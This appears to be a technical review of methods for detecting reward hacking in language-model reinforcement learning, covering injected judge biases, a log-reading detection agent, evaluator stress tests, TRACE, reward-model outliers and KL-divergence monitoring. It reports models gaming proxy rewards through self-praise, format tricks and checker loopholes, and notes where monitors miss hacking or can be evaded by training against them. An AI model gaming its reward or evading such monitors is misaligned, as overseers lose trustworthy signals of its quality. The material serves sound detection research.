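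Uncertainty-penalised PPO lowers the reward for answers whose scores are uncertain. It measures uncertainty by scoring each answer four times with random parts of the reward model switched off, then subtracts the weighted spread of those scores from the reward. Hacking was about a fifth to a quarter less common than under aggressive PPO, but the 95% confidence intervals for both reductions include zero. Abahana treats the result as only suggestive.

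The study mainly argues that averages can hide hacking on individual prompts. In 3 of 12 settings, no change in the checkpoint averages counted as hacking, but some prompt-level changes did. For example, between steps 600 and 1,000 of aggressive PPO, the average proxy reward fell and the average judge score rose, yet 12 of the 64 prompts moved in the hacking direction. The count of three settings is fragile, because its confidence interval runs from 0% to 50% of settings and one of the three (a KL coefficient of 0.01) qualifies because of a single prompt.

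Noise could account for many of the prompt-level cases. The study treated any change larger than 0.00000001 as real and asked each judge for only one score per answer. Counting only changes of at least 0.2 reduces the prompt-level cases from 127 to 86 and the checkpoint-average cases from four to zero. Even this stricter threshold would count a change that arose only because a judge scored the same answer 6 one time and 5 another.

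The counts are close to what unrelated scores would produce. Under aggressive PPO, the proxy and the main judge's score both changed in 120 transitions. The proxy rose in 63 of them, and the judge's score fell in 64. If the two directions were independent, the proxy would rise while the judge's score fell in about 34 transitions, and the study found 37. This could mean that the proxy no longer tracks quality, or that the scores are too noisy to show whether it does.

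Abahana also reports that hacking recurred on 38 of the 64 prompts and concludes that it concentrates on particular prompts. If 127 cases were scattered at random over 64 prompts, about 38 prompts would also have two or more.

Prompt-level results are still worth keeping, but any noisy run will contain prompts where the proxy rose and the judge's score fell. A monitor could sample several answers per prompt and look for groups of related prompts whose verified scores fall at more than one checkpoint.

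### Predicting hacking before the next checkpoint

Abahana also trained a classifier to predict which prompts would show reward hacking at the next transition. The classifier used only data from before the transition, including the previous proxy and judge scores, disagreement between the judges, the reward model's uncertainty, the KL divergence, and the length and repetitiveness of the response. Abahana trained it on a random 70% of the transitions and tested it on the rest.

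The simplest version, a logistic regression, reached a ROC-AUC of 0.821. This is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen hacking case above a randomly chosen case of any other kind, and guessing would give 0.5. At its alarm threshold, recall was 0.789 and precision was 0.167. Hacking made up 6.6% of the test set, so these rates imply the following counts:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
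| Reward hacking | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Anything else | 150 | 388 | 538 |

The classifier found 30 of the 38 hacking cases, but 150 of its 180 alarms, or five in six, were false. It could still help reviewers decide where to look. Reading the 180 flagged transitions would uncover 30 cases, while reading 180 at random would uncover about 12. If hacking were rarer, at 1% of transitions, and the error rates stayed the same, about 35 of every 36 alarms would be false.

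It is also unclear what the classifier learned. The strongest predictor of hacking was a high previous score from the main judge, and a low previous proxy reward also predicted it. Because scores are partly luck, an unusually high one tends to be followed by a lower one, and an unusually low one by a higher one. If the judge's score falls back while the proxy reward recovers, this meets the study's definition of reward hacking even if the policy has not changed. Much of the classifier's ROC-AUC could therefore come from predicting noise.

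The random split is another weakness, as Abahana acknowledges. Transitions from the same prompts and training runs appear in both the training and test sets, so the result is weak evidence of performance on a new run. The study also has a single author and used models far smaller than those now in use.

A more direct approach is to test what the policy has learned about its scorer. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. They probed how well each model could judge whether code was correct, predict whether the tests would accept it and reason about the difference. The probe score predicted when sustained hacking would begin and how severe it would become, even while visible hacking was still rare. A team using this score as an alarm would also need to know how often it rises in runs where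 the model never goes on to hack.

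## Dating the onset and detecting hacking without a trusted score

An alarm shows that a run has gone wrong by a certain checkpoint. Identifying which earlier checkpoints are still sound also requires the *onset*, the step at which hacking starts according to a stated rule. It is hard to check whether such a rule gives the right step in an ordinary run, because judges have several biases at once, shortcuts spread gradually, and nobody knows when the model began to exploit one.

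### Adding a known bias to the judge

Wang and colleagues got around this in their study of rubric-based training by adding the bias themselves. Their test environment is called CHERRL, for Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL. One judge grades each answer against a rubric, and its grade serves as the clean score. Another judge looks only for one chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy trains on

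proxy reward = clean score + 0.5 b,

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers log the two parts separately, so they can see how much of any rise in reward comes from the bonus.

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. They tried four features: particular words (lexical bias), warm closing phrases (tone), praise of the answer itself (self-praise) and a fixed three-part layout (format). They ran each feature once on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and once on HealthBench.

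The onset rule combines the reward gap, measured here against the clean score, with the share of high-scoring outputs (proxy reward of at least 0.99) in which a pattern-matching program finds the shortcut. Both measurements are smoothed over five steps, and the onset is the first step at which both reach their thresholds.

Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so the reference onset is based on 12 pairs. The gap threshold is 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, and the shortcut threshold is 15%, 20%, 25% or 30%. Each pair gives an onset date, and the reference onset is the most common date, or the earliest of the most common dates if there is a tie. The distance between the earliest and latest dates from all 12 pairs shows how much the onset date depends on the thresholds.

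In this design, the clean score cancels out, so the gap equals 0.5 times the share of outputs that earned the bonus. A gap of 0.10 means that 20% of outputs earned it. The cancellation also means that errors in the clean score can't shift the gap. This matters because when two of the researchers graded a sample of answers, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average, about as much as the gap thresholds.

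The share of answers using the shortcut rises early among high scorers, because an answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to enter that group, while an answer without it needs 0.99. Neither measurement requires the clean score to fall, so the rule dates the spread of the shortcut, and a drop in verified results may come later.

### When the shortcuts appeared

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, with onsets from step 68 to step 478.

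| Task | Bias | Onset | Range over the 12 threshold pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

No hacking appeared with the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced the rewarded feature in either case, so the bonus had little chance to reinforce it.

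Across reasonable thresholds, the onset varies by 14 steps or less in four of the runs, but by 142 steps in the format run. Reporting only "step 301" for the format run, without the range, would suggest a sudden change that didn't happen.

The odds ratio measures how strongly a shortcut is associated with good answers before hacking starts. It uses outputs from the first 60 steps and counts an answer as good if its clean score is above 0.5. If 10% of good answers and 17% of poor ones contained self-praise, for example, the ratio would be (0.10/0.90) / (0.17/0.83), or 0.54. Shortcuts with ratios near 1 appeared early, and self-praise, which was associated with poor answers, appeared last. This is probably because training reinforces whole answers, so a shortcut that often appears in good answers becomes more likely along with them, while one associated with poor answers has to overcome the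 penalty they receive.

Six runs are not much evidence, though, and a follow-up test weakens the case. The researchers repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship held, but their figures mostly contradict this. At both settings, the HealthBench lexical run had a lower odds ratio than the VerInstruct format run (0.79 against 0.88, and 0.87 against 0.95), so hacking should have started later in the HealthBench run, but it started about 190 steps earlier each time. How often the model initially produces a feature may matter at least as much as the odds ratio, which is also the suggested explanation for the two runs without hacking.

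Once the model had found a shortcut, use of it usually grew fast. In the HealthBench lexical run, prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. Evaluating every 20 steps, as Yang and colleagues did, could have missed the whole rise. The format shortcut spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% whatever the size of the bonus. The model apparently had to learn the three-part layout before it could exploit it. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced that layout 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time.

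### What the shortcuts cost

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, and on a benchmark close to the training task. For the VerInstruct runs, that benchmark was IFBench, another test of instruction following.

| Bias during training | HealthBench runs: HealthBench | HealthBench runs: Arena-Hard | VerInstruct runs: IFBench | VerInstruct runs: Arena-Hard |
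|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.8 | 10.3 | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| None | 47.4 | 10.6 | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Lexical | 44.4 | 10.5 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | No hacking | No hacking |
| Format | No hacking | No hacking | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

Self-praise had the latest onset on both tasks and did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model scored 47.4 after clean training and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. A late onset therefore doesn't mean that hacking will be mild. The lexical and tone runs on HealthBench lost much of the benefit of training but still finished slightly above the untrained model, so they would not count as reward hacking under the definition based on a reference policy.

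The VerInstruct model that learned to praise itself scored 9.6 points below the cleanly trained model on IFBench but 2 points above it on Arena-Hard, so a team choosing between them on Arena-Hard alone would have picked the hacked model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores to some of the same habits.

### Finding the onset from logs alone

Outside an experiment like this, a monitor may have only the training logs and the proxy scores. The researchers built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) for this case. It is a language model with tools for reading logs, counting patterns and running Python. It can access each prompt, output, step number, proxy score and rubric, but not the clean score or the bonus.

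The agent narrows down the onset in stages. In one HealthBench run, it sampled outputs from early, middle and late in training and noticed that late answers tended to end by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more. It measured how often the phrase appeared at widely spaced checkpoints, then searched more closely where use began to rise. It put the onset at step 91, the same as the reference.

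The researchers compared it with Claude Code and two fixed monitors. Claude Code received the same files and a general instruction to look for reward hacking. The fixed monitors read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps, three examples at a time, and judged each step separately.

| Detector | Total error over six runs (steps) | Total distance outside the reference ranges | Runs missed |
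|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |
| Fixed monitor with proxy scores | 300 (three runs) | 255 (three runs) | 3 |

The best version had a total error of 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run, where its date still fell inside the reference range. It was within 16 steps on each of the other runs. Part of its advantage comes from the procedure, since Claude Code running on the same Qwen3.5-plus model had a total error of 198 steps.

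Both fixed monitors missed all three HealthBench runs, and access to the proxy score didn't help. An offer to answer further questions looks harmless in any single answer and becomes suspicious only when a reader compares late outputs with early ones. An agent can make a similar mistake if it searches too little. In a development run with an older model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints and confidently dated the onset to step 631, while the reference onset is step 116.

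RHDA also cost about 5 cents per run, compared with roughly $1.50 for Claude Code with Opus or Sonnet. To follow the same procedure by hand, a person would look for a habit common in high-scoring outputs from late in training, measure how often it appears at a few spaced checkpoints, and then read the outputs closely around the point where it starts to increase.

These results don't show how well the agent would work as an alarm. All six test runs contained hacking, so its false-alarm rate wasn't measured, though the two runs without hacking were an obvious way to test it. The agent also read each log after training had ended, so it could identify the shortcut in late outputs, where it was blatant, and then trace it back to earlier ones. A live monitor at step 100 wouldn't have those late outputs.

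The version of RHDA running on Qwen3.5-397B dated the onset of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but misidentified the shortcut as a formatting template. Each run in the test had only one shortcut, and every shortcut left visible words or structure in the output. Hacking that changes the substance of an answer, such as subtly wrong medical advice, would be harder to find with this method.

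### Stress-testing the evaluator

A monitor who can query the judge can run an *evaluator stress test* instead of relying on past outputs. The test changes features of an answer that shouldn't affect its score and checks whether the score moves. If an answer loses much of its score when the monitor turns its bullet points into paragraphs, the model was probably earning reward for the bullet points.

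Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, add such a test to the correlation detector from their earlier work. For each answer they make five versions with a different format and five with different wording in the same format. Let Δ_f be the original score minus the average score of the reformatted versions, and Δ_c the same for the reworded versions. The test statistic is

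G = Δ_f / (Δ_f + Δ_c + ε),

where ε is a small constant. They flag an answer when G exceeds 0.6, a threshold they tuned on answers that people had labelled. Suppose an answer scores 8.0, its reformatted versions average 6.5 and its reworded versions average 7.5. Then Δ_f is 1.5, Δ_c is 0.5 and G is about 0.75, so the test flags it.

Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but in their example of format exploitation Δ_f is 0.31 and Δ_c is −0.12, which makes G about 1.6. If the two effects had been equal and opposite, the denominator in the formula for G would have been almost zero, so anyone using the test needs a rule for negative effects.

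Another problem is that Δ_c is supposed to measure sensitivity to content, but the reworded versions must pass automatic checks that their meaning is unchanged. A judge that scored only substance would give nearly the same score after either kind of edit, so G would be a ratio of two small, noisy numbers. It seems safer to check directly whether Δ_f grows during training.

The experiments used Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained by two methods against two judges, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. The tasks were summarisation, following instructions, refusing unsafe requests, and long answers with citations. People labelled 1,200 instances and marked about 17% of them as gaming the judge. The full detector combines the stress test, the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and a check that the reasoning is valid. The paper's headline precision of 74.2% and recall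 of 78.6% match its results for summaries judged by GPT-4. Across all tasks and judges, precision was 71.7% and recall 75.2%, which implies roughly 154 correct alarms, 61 false ones and 51 missed cases.

Someone without a trusted score can't use all of that, because the correlation with human ratings can't be tracked without those ratings. The paper claims its detector gave warning a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline, but that warning depends on the same correlation. With GPT-4 as judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the detector raised its alarm at the fourth. For flagging individual answers, however, the stress test contributed the most. Removing it lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694, while removing the correlation lowered it to 0.706 and removing the reasoning check lowered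 it to 0.714.

The stress test works only on the features it changes, as a separate comparison of recall makes clear:

| Kind of gaming | Stress test alone | Correlation with human ratings | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

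An invented citation is still invented when it moves from a paragraph to a bullet point, so the score hardly changes. A stable score is therefore evidence against hacking only through the features the stress test varied. The edits can also change a response's meaning. About 6% of the reformatted versions failed the checks on meaning, and when the researchers used such versions anyway, the false-positive rate rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

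Akter and colleagues assume that the judge stays fixed during training. For a judge that changes, they suggest running the test on a frozen copy, which would suit a model that scores its own answers, but they haven't tried it. They also tuned models to keep gaming the judge while passing the stress test, and precision dropped to 65.9%, an early indication of the risk in training against a detector. (The 78.4% precision that the paper reports for games and simulated robots comes from six other detectors, some of which need the true reward.)

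### Outliers inside the reward model

Another approach is to examine how a reward model represents an answer before scoring it. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called InfoRM to compress each answer into a compact set of numbers, keeping what helps predict human preferences and discarding the rest. In this compressed space, hacked answers tended to lie far from the reference policy's answers, while normal answers from the trained policy stayed close.

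They measure how far with the Mahalanobis distance, which resembles counting standard deviations from an average but allows for several measurements that vary together:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

Here h is the representation of one answer, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's answers. If those answers follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² has a known distribution, which can be used to compute a p-value for each answer. Miao and colleagues suggest flagging answers with p below 0.01. In two dimensions, these are answers with a distance above about 3.03. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability is the share of answers flagged, and a rise in this share is the warning sign.

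If the representations were normally distributed, 1% of the reference policy's own answers would be flagged by chance. Real representations may have thicker tails, so a team should measure this rate on new answers from the reference policy before treating a flag rate of, say, 3% as a warning.

Miao and colleagues found the outlier pattern across four language models and 15 datasets, which is broader testing than most detectors have had. However, they used GPT-4 to decide which answers were hacked, so the result partly shows that one automated judge agrees with another. The method also assumes that unfamiliar means bad. A policy that discovered a better way of answering could land far from the reference too, and a hack that the reference policy already used often would not stand out. (KL divergence shares both weaknesses, although it compares token probabilities instead of a reward model's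 representations.)

It also requires access to the internals of a reward model with this kind of compressed space. A majority-vote proxy has no reward model, and a team that uses a judge through an API can't inspect the judge's representations.

### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needed

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating can miss them, because the reasoning may look sound even when the answer came from a loophole. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) that doesn't rely on the content of the reasoning. It assumes that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem, so a cheating model should be able to get its reward after very little reasoning.

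TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer each time and records the average proxy reward. In mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers at each cut. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of reasoning kept. An invented example shows the difference:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
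| Honest answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Hacked answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Both answers earn full reward, but the model barely needed its reasoning to produce the hacked one. TRACE flags an answer if its score exceeds the average for the model before reinforcement learning, so it needs no labelled examples of hacking. But it assumes that the initial model wasn't already exploiting the loophole.

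The researchers planted loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks and trained Qwen2.5 models to exploit them. In one mathematics version, the prompt contained the right answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. Some models learned to reason normally and put a minus sign in front of the result, which a monitor reading the reasoning could hardly distinguish from honest work. TRACE detected this because these models also gave negative answers when forced to stop early. In one coding version, the checker passed any program containing the word "else".

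The researchers identified hacked answers by changing the loophole. If a model failed when the prompt contained a wrong hint, it had been copying the hint. A team that already suspects a particular leak could run the same check.

In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the model's reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1. Training statistics did not reveal the hacking, because reasoning length and KL divergence changed in similar ways in a model that learned to hack and in one trained without the loophole.

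TRACE can miss some kinds of hacking. The smallest coding model learned to skip its reasoning when the checker rewarded "else", so there was no reasoning to truncate. An agent that works hard to find hidden tests would also violate the assumption that cheating takes less effort than solving the task. TRACE could also wrongly flag an honest model that has become better at a task and so needs less reasoning. The cleanly trained model's TRACE score stayed flat in these experiments, but a long run that greatly improved a model might raise its score above the threshold.

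That possibility matters for self-defined objectives, on which Wang and colleagues did not test the method. Under majority voting, the proxy reward for a forced early answer would be its agreement with the vote. The model that collapsed to answering 1 for every question would earn full reward at every cut, so its TRACE score would be close to the maximum. But a model that had become certain of the right answer would also score highly. With this kind of reward, a rising TRACE score would indicate sharpening but not whether the sharpened answers were right.

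## Measuring KL divergence and reading its rise

A team can measure KL divergence using only the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy assign to the same text, without an answer key, a second judge or access to a reward model's internals. However, the team can't use it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### From sampled answers to one number

A monitoring program estimates the KL divergence by sampling answers from the trained policy and computing each token's probability under both the policy and the reference model. For each token, it takes the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. It sums these logs over each answer, then averages the sums over many answers to many prompts.

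The answers have to come from the trained policy, because the definition averages over that policy's outputs. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, call this direction the reverse KL divergence and describe it as the usual choice in training language models. The forward version averages over the reference policy's answers, which would hardly ever include a habit the model picked up during training. Reusing old answers can also bias the estimate. According to the documentation for TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library from PyTorch, the library's estimator is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the policy being measured. Large training runs often save time by generating answers with a slightly outdated copy of the model, which makes their logged KL values approximate.

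Software may report KL divergence as a total for each answer or as an average per token, and the two can differ by a factor of several hundred. For a 400-token answer, 0.01 nats per token is 4 nats in total. Von Csefalvay's sample code prints a warning when the logged KL divergence exceeds 0.5. Most useful training would trigger that warning if the log contains totals, but with per-token averages, a 400-token answer could reach 200 nats without triggering it.

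Each version can also mislead. The total grows when answers get longer, even if the average change per token stays the same. The per-token average dilutes a change confined to a few tokens. If training makes one decisive token a hundred times as likely, that token contributes 4.6 nats, but the average over 400 tokens rises by only about 0.01 nats. It is best to log both, along with answer length.

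### What resetting the reference hides

Shah and colleagues measured every run from the initial model. This is the right choice for monitoring, but some training schemes replace the reference with the latest model every so often. The earlier example of majority voting, in which the odds of answer A grow sixfold each round, shows how this affects the log:

| Round | Share of A | KL from the previous round's model (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
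|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.054 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 0.010 | 0.491 |

With resets, the log contains only the third column, so the run seems to be settling down even though the model is moving further from where it started. Adding up the logged values gives 0.290 nats, which is less than the true figure of 0.491.

The discrepancy can be much larger over many resets. Suppose ten stages each move the model by 0.1 nats in the same direction, and the square roots of the divergences add. The model ends up 10 nats from the original, though no entry in the log exceeds 0.1. A team that resets its reference should keep a frozen copy of the original model and also measure KL divergence from it.

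PPO limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which Gao and colleagues distinguish from movement away from the initial policy. The logged KL divergence from the recent version can stay low throughout a run even if the policy drifts far from where it started. Von Csefalvay notes that the GRPO software he describes logs KL divergence only when the penalty coefficient beta is above zero, so a team that trains without a KL penalty has to add the measurement itself.

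### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways to estimate the divergence from samples. Let r be the reference policy's probability of a sampled answer divided by the trained policy's probability. The estimators are

- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = ½ (ln r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r

In the two-answer example, training raised A from 60% to 90% and cut B from 40% to 10%, so r is 0.6/0.9 for A and 0.4/0.1 for B.

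| | Share of samples | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.667 | 0.405 | 0.082 | 0.072 |
| B | 10% | 4 | −1.386 | 0.961 | 1.614 |
| Weighted average | | 1 | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.226 |

The exact divergence is 0.226 nats, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is a quarter too low.

The k1 estimate is the log-ratio, which is negative for any answer that the trained policy gives less often than the reference did. An average over a few samples can therefore be negative, even though the true divergence can't be. With ten samples in this example, the average is negative whenever three or more are B, which happens about 7% of the time.

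The k3 estimator fixes this by adding r − 1. Since r averages to 1 over the trained policy's outputs, the extra term does not change the mean. Since ln r is never larger than r − 1, no sample can give a negative value.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of a single k1 sample was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At 0.5 nats, the ratios were much closer, at 2 for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3, but k2 was 25% too high. He concluded that k3 seemed strictly better than k2.

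Later work on language models makes k3 look less safe. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and drew 4,000 samples for each of 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16 nats, while k3 gave 6.28 ± 2.54. k3 varied more because the original model often wrote negative reviews and the tuned one hardly ever did, so r was enormous whenever a negative review was sampled.

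Amini and colleagues applied k3 to the ratio for the whole answer. Shah and colleagues describe computing k3 for each token and adding the results, which reduces extreme values. If the ratio r is 1.05 for each of 100 tokens, the whole-answer ratio is 131.5 and k3 is about 126 nats, while the token-by-token total is 0.12 nats. Both versions are unbiased in theory, but the whole-answer version depends heavily on rare samples that a small batch will usually miss.

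Amini and colleagues recommend computing the exact KL divergence at each position in a sampled answer over the whole vocabulary, including the tokens the model did not choose. The resulting estimate is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of k1. On the film reviews, it was 6.76 ± 0.11 nats. The method needs little extra computation because a model already calculates these probabilities when it generates each token. It seems the best choice for monitoring when the software exposes all the probabilities.

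### Setting an alarm level

KL divergence normally grows during reinforcement learning, so a rise is not a warning in itself. Because it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when there is no KL penalty, even a healthy run seems to speed up on a plot of the raw values. Taking the square root turns the expected curve into a straight line, which makes a real change easier to see. In this invented run, something happens between steps 400 and 500:

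| Step | KL (nats) | Change in KL | Square root of KL | Change in square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | | 0.71 | |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| 500 | 18.0 | 10.0 | 4.24 | 1.41 |

An alarm based on acceleration in the raw values would have sounded by step 300. The square root rises steadily until step 400, after which its slope doubles. The self-trained model that ended up answering 1 to every question showed a sudden jump of this kind, but only when its accuracy was already collapsing. According to von Csefalvay, a spike often comes from a batch of data that the model handles very differently from the reference model, which makes that batch the first thing to inspect.

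The level of KL divergence that is dangerous varies from run to run. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label data for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula for true performance depends on both the KL divergence and the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. A divergence that is safe with a proxy trained on plenty of preference data may therefore be well past the point where true performance peaks with a proxy trained on little.

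Reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so an alarm level set for one method does not suit the other. Gao and colleagues also note that some changes to a policy raise the divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold score, and that PPO's limit on each update slows the growth of KL divergence from the initial model. Changing that limit can therefore shift the whole curve.

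A team can set a more defensible alarm level from its own earlier runs in which verified results kept improving. These runs should share the new run's optimiser, learning rate, KL penalty, reference model, prompts and maximum answer length. They give a normal range for the divergence and its slope at each step.

Setting a reliable range takes more healthy runs than most teams have. If the alarm sounds when a new run's KL divergence is higher than in all five healthy runs at the same step, a sixth healthy run has a one-in-six chance of setting it off at that step, and a greater chance of setting it off at some point in training. A 5% false-alarm rate at a single step takes 19 healthy runs. With fewer, an alarm is better used to trigger an extra round of verified tests than to stop the run.

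In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that the onset of hacking in coding models varied substantially even between repeats of the same training recipe, and that the initial hacking rate did not by itself determine the onset. They therefore use a simulator fitted to a handful of smaller runs to predict a distribution of onset steps instead of a single step. For the same reason, the KL value at which one run began to hack is a poor alarm level for the next.

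### Large harmless changes and small harmful ones

Even a well-chosen band will produce false alarms and misses, because the size of a change is weak evidence of its effect on the goal. Each invented example below uses a single prompt.

| What training changed | KL (nats) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model always puts its final answer in a box, up from 5% of the time | 3.00 | None on correctness |
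| The model solves a problem 90% of the time, up from 1% | 3.82 | A large real gain |
| Answer B, the correct one, falls from 40% to 10% | 0.226 | Accuracy falls by three-quarters |
| An exploit with a reference probability of one in a million now appears in 1% of outputs | 0.082 | One output in a hundred is a hack |

An alarm set at 1 nat would go off for the change in format and the real improvement, but not for the two harmful changes. Longer answers can also cause a false alarm. At 0.01 nats per token, lengthening an answer from 300 to 900 tokens raises its total KL divergence from 3 nats to 9.

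A team can check how much of a rise in KL divergence comes from a harmless habit by measuring how often the habit appears under each policy and computing the divergence between the two frequencies. This divergence is part of the total. If the total is 3.4 nats and the boxed answers account for 3.0, only 0.4 nats remain to be explained.

Misses are harder to deal with. The calculation for the rare exploit is

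KL = 0.01 ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

The exploit has become 10,000 times as likely, but the logarithm reduces that factor to 9.2, which the average then weights by only 1%, the share of outputs that contain the exploit. If the exploit spread to 10% of outputs, the divergence would be 1.06 nats, and at 50% it would be 6.2. By then, anyone reading the outputs would have noticed the exploit. Wang and colleagues likewise argue in their survey of reward hacking that a policy can adopt a flattering tone with very little effect on its overall KL divergence.

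Sampling makes the problem worse. A batch of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no example of the exploit, in which case k1 gives about −0.01 nats. Amini and colleagues' exact method does better if the exploit starts with a distinctive token, because that token's raised probability contributes to the estimate at that position even when the model does not choose it.

Another remedy is to look at extreme values as well as the average. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that KL divergence counts large log-ratios only in proportion to their size, and they favour the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself and subtracts 1. The chi-squared divergence is 0.375 for the two-answer example and 100 for the rare exploit, which reverses their order under KL divergence. Chi-squared estimates are unreliable in small batches because a few samples dominate them. A simpler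 option is to record the highest log-ratios in each batch and read the answers that produced them.

Small changes can also add up when an agent makes a long series of decisions. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each decision, because the proxy penalised cost. Each choice looked close to the reference's, but typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. For agents, it is worth comparing the situations the two policies reach, as well as their choices at each step.

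### Distance from a trusted policy as a detector

These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often distance detects hacking in practice. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced the first benchmark for detecting a hacking policy by its distance from a trusted one. It used nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced the goal with a related quantity, and one measured the right thing over too small an area.

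They then varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. More capable agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell abruptly once the agent passed a certain size. The earlier example of blocked on-ramps comes from one of these tasks, where small models still let the car merge and only larger ones stopped it. Pan and colleagues concluded that researchers could not predict every case of hacking by extrapolating from smaller agents.

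The detection benchmark, Polynomaly, has a trusted policy of small or medium size for each of five tasks. One of the researchers labelled the other policies as acceptable or problematic, leaving out unclear cases. The detectors compared the trusted policy's action probabilities with those of an unknown policy, in the situations that the unknown policy reached. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, which are related to KL divergence but have an upper limit. The scores below are ROC-AUCs, where 50% is chance.

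| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, area too small | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed replaces commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
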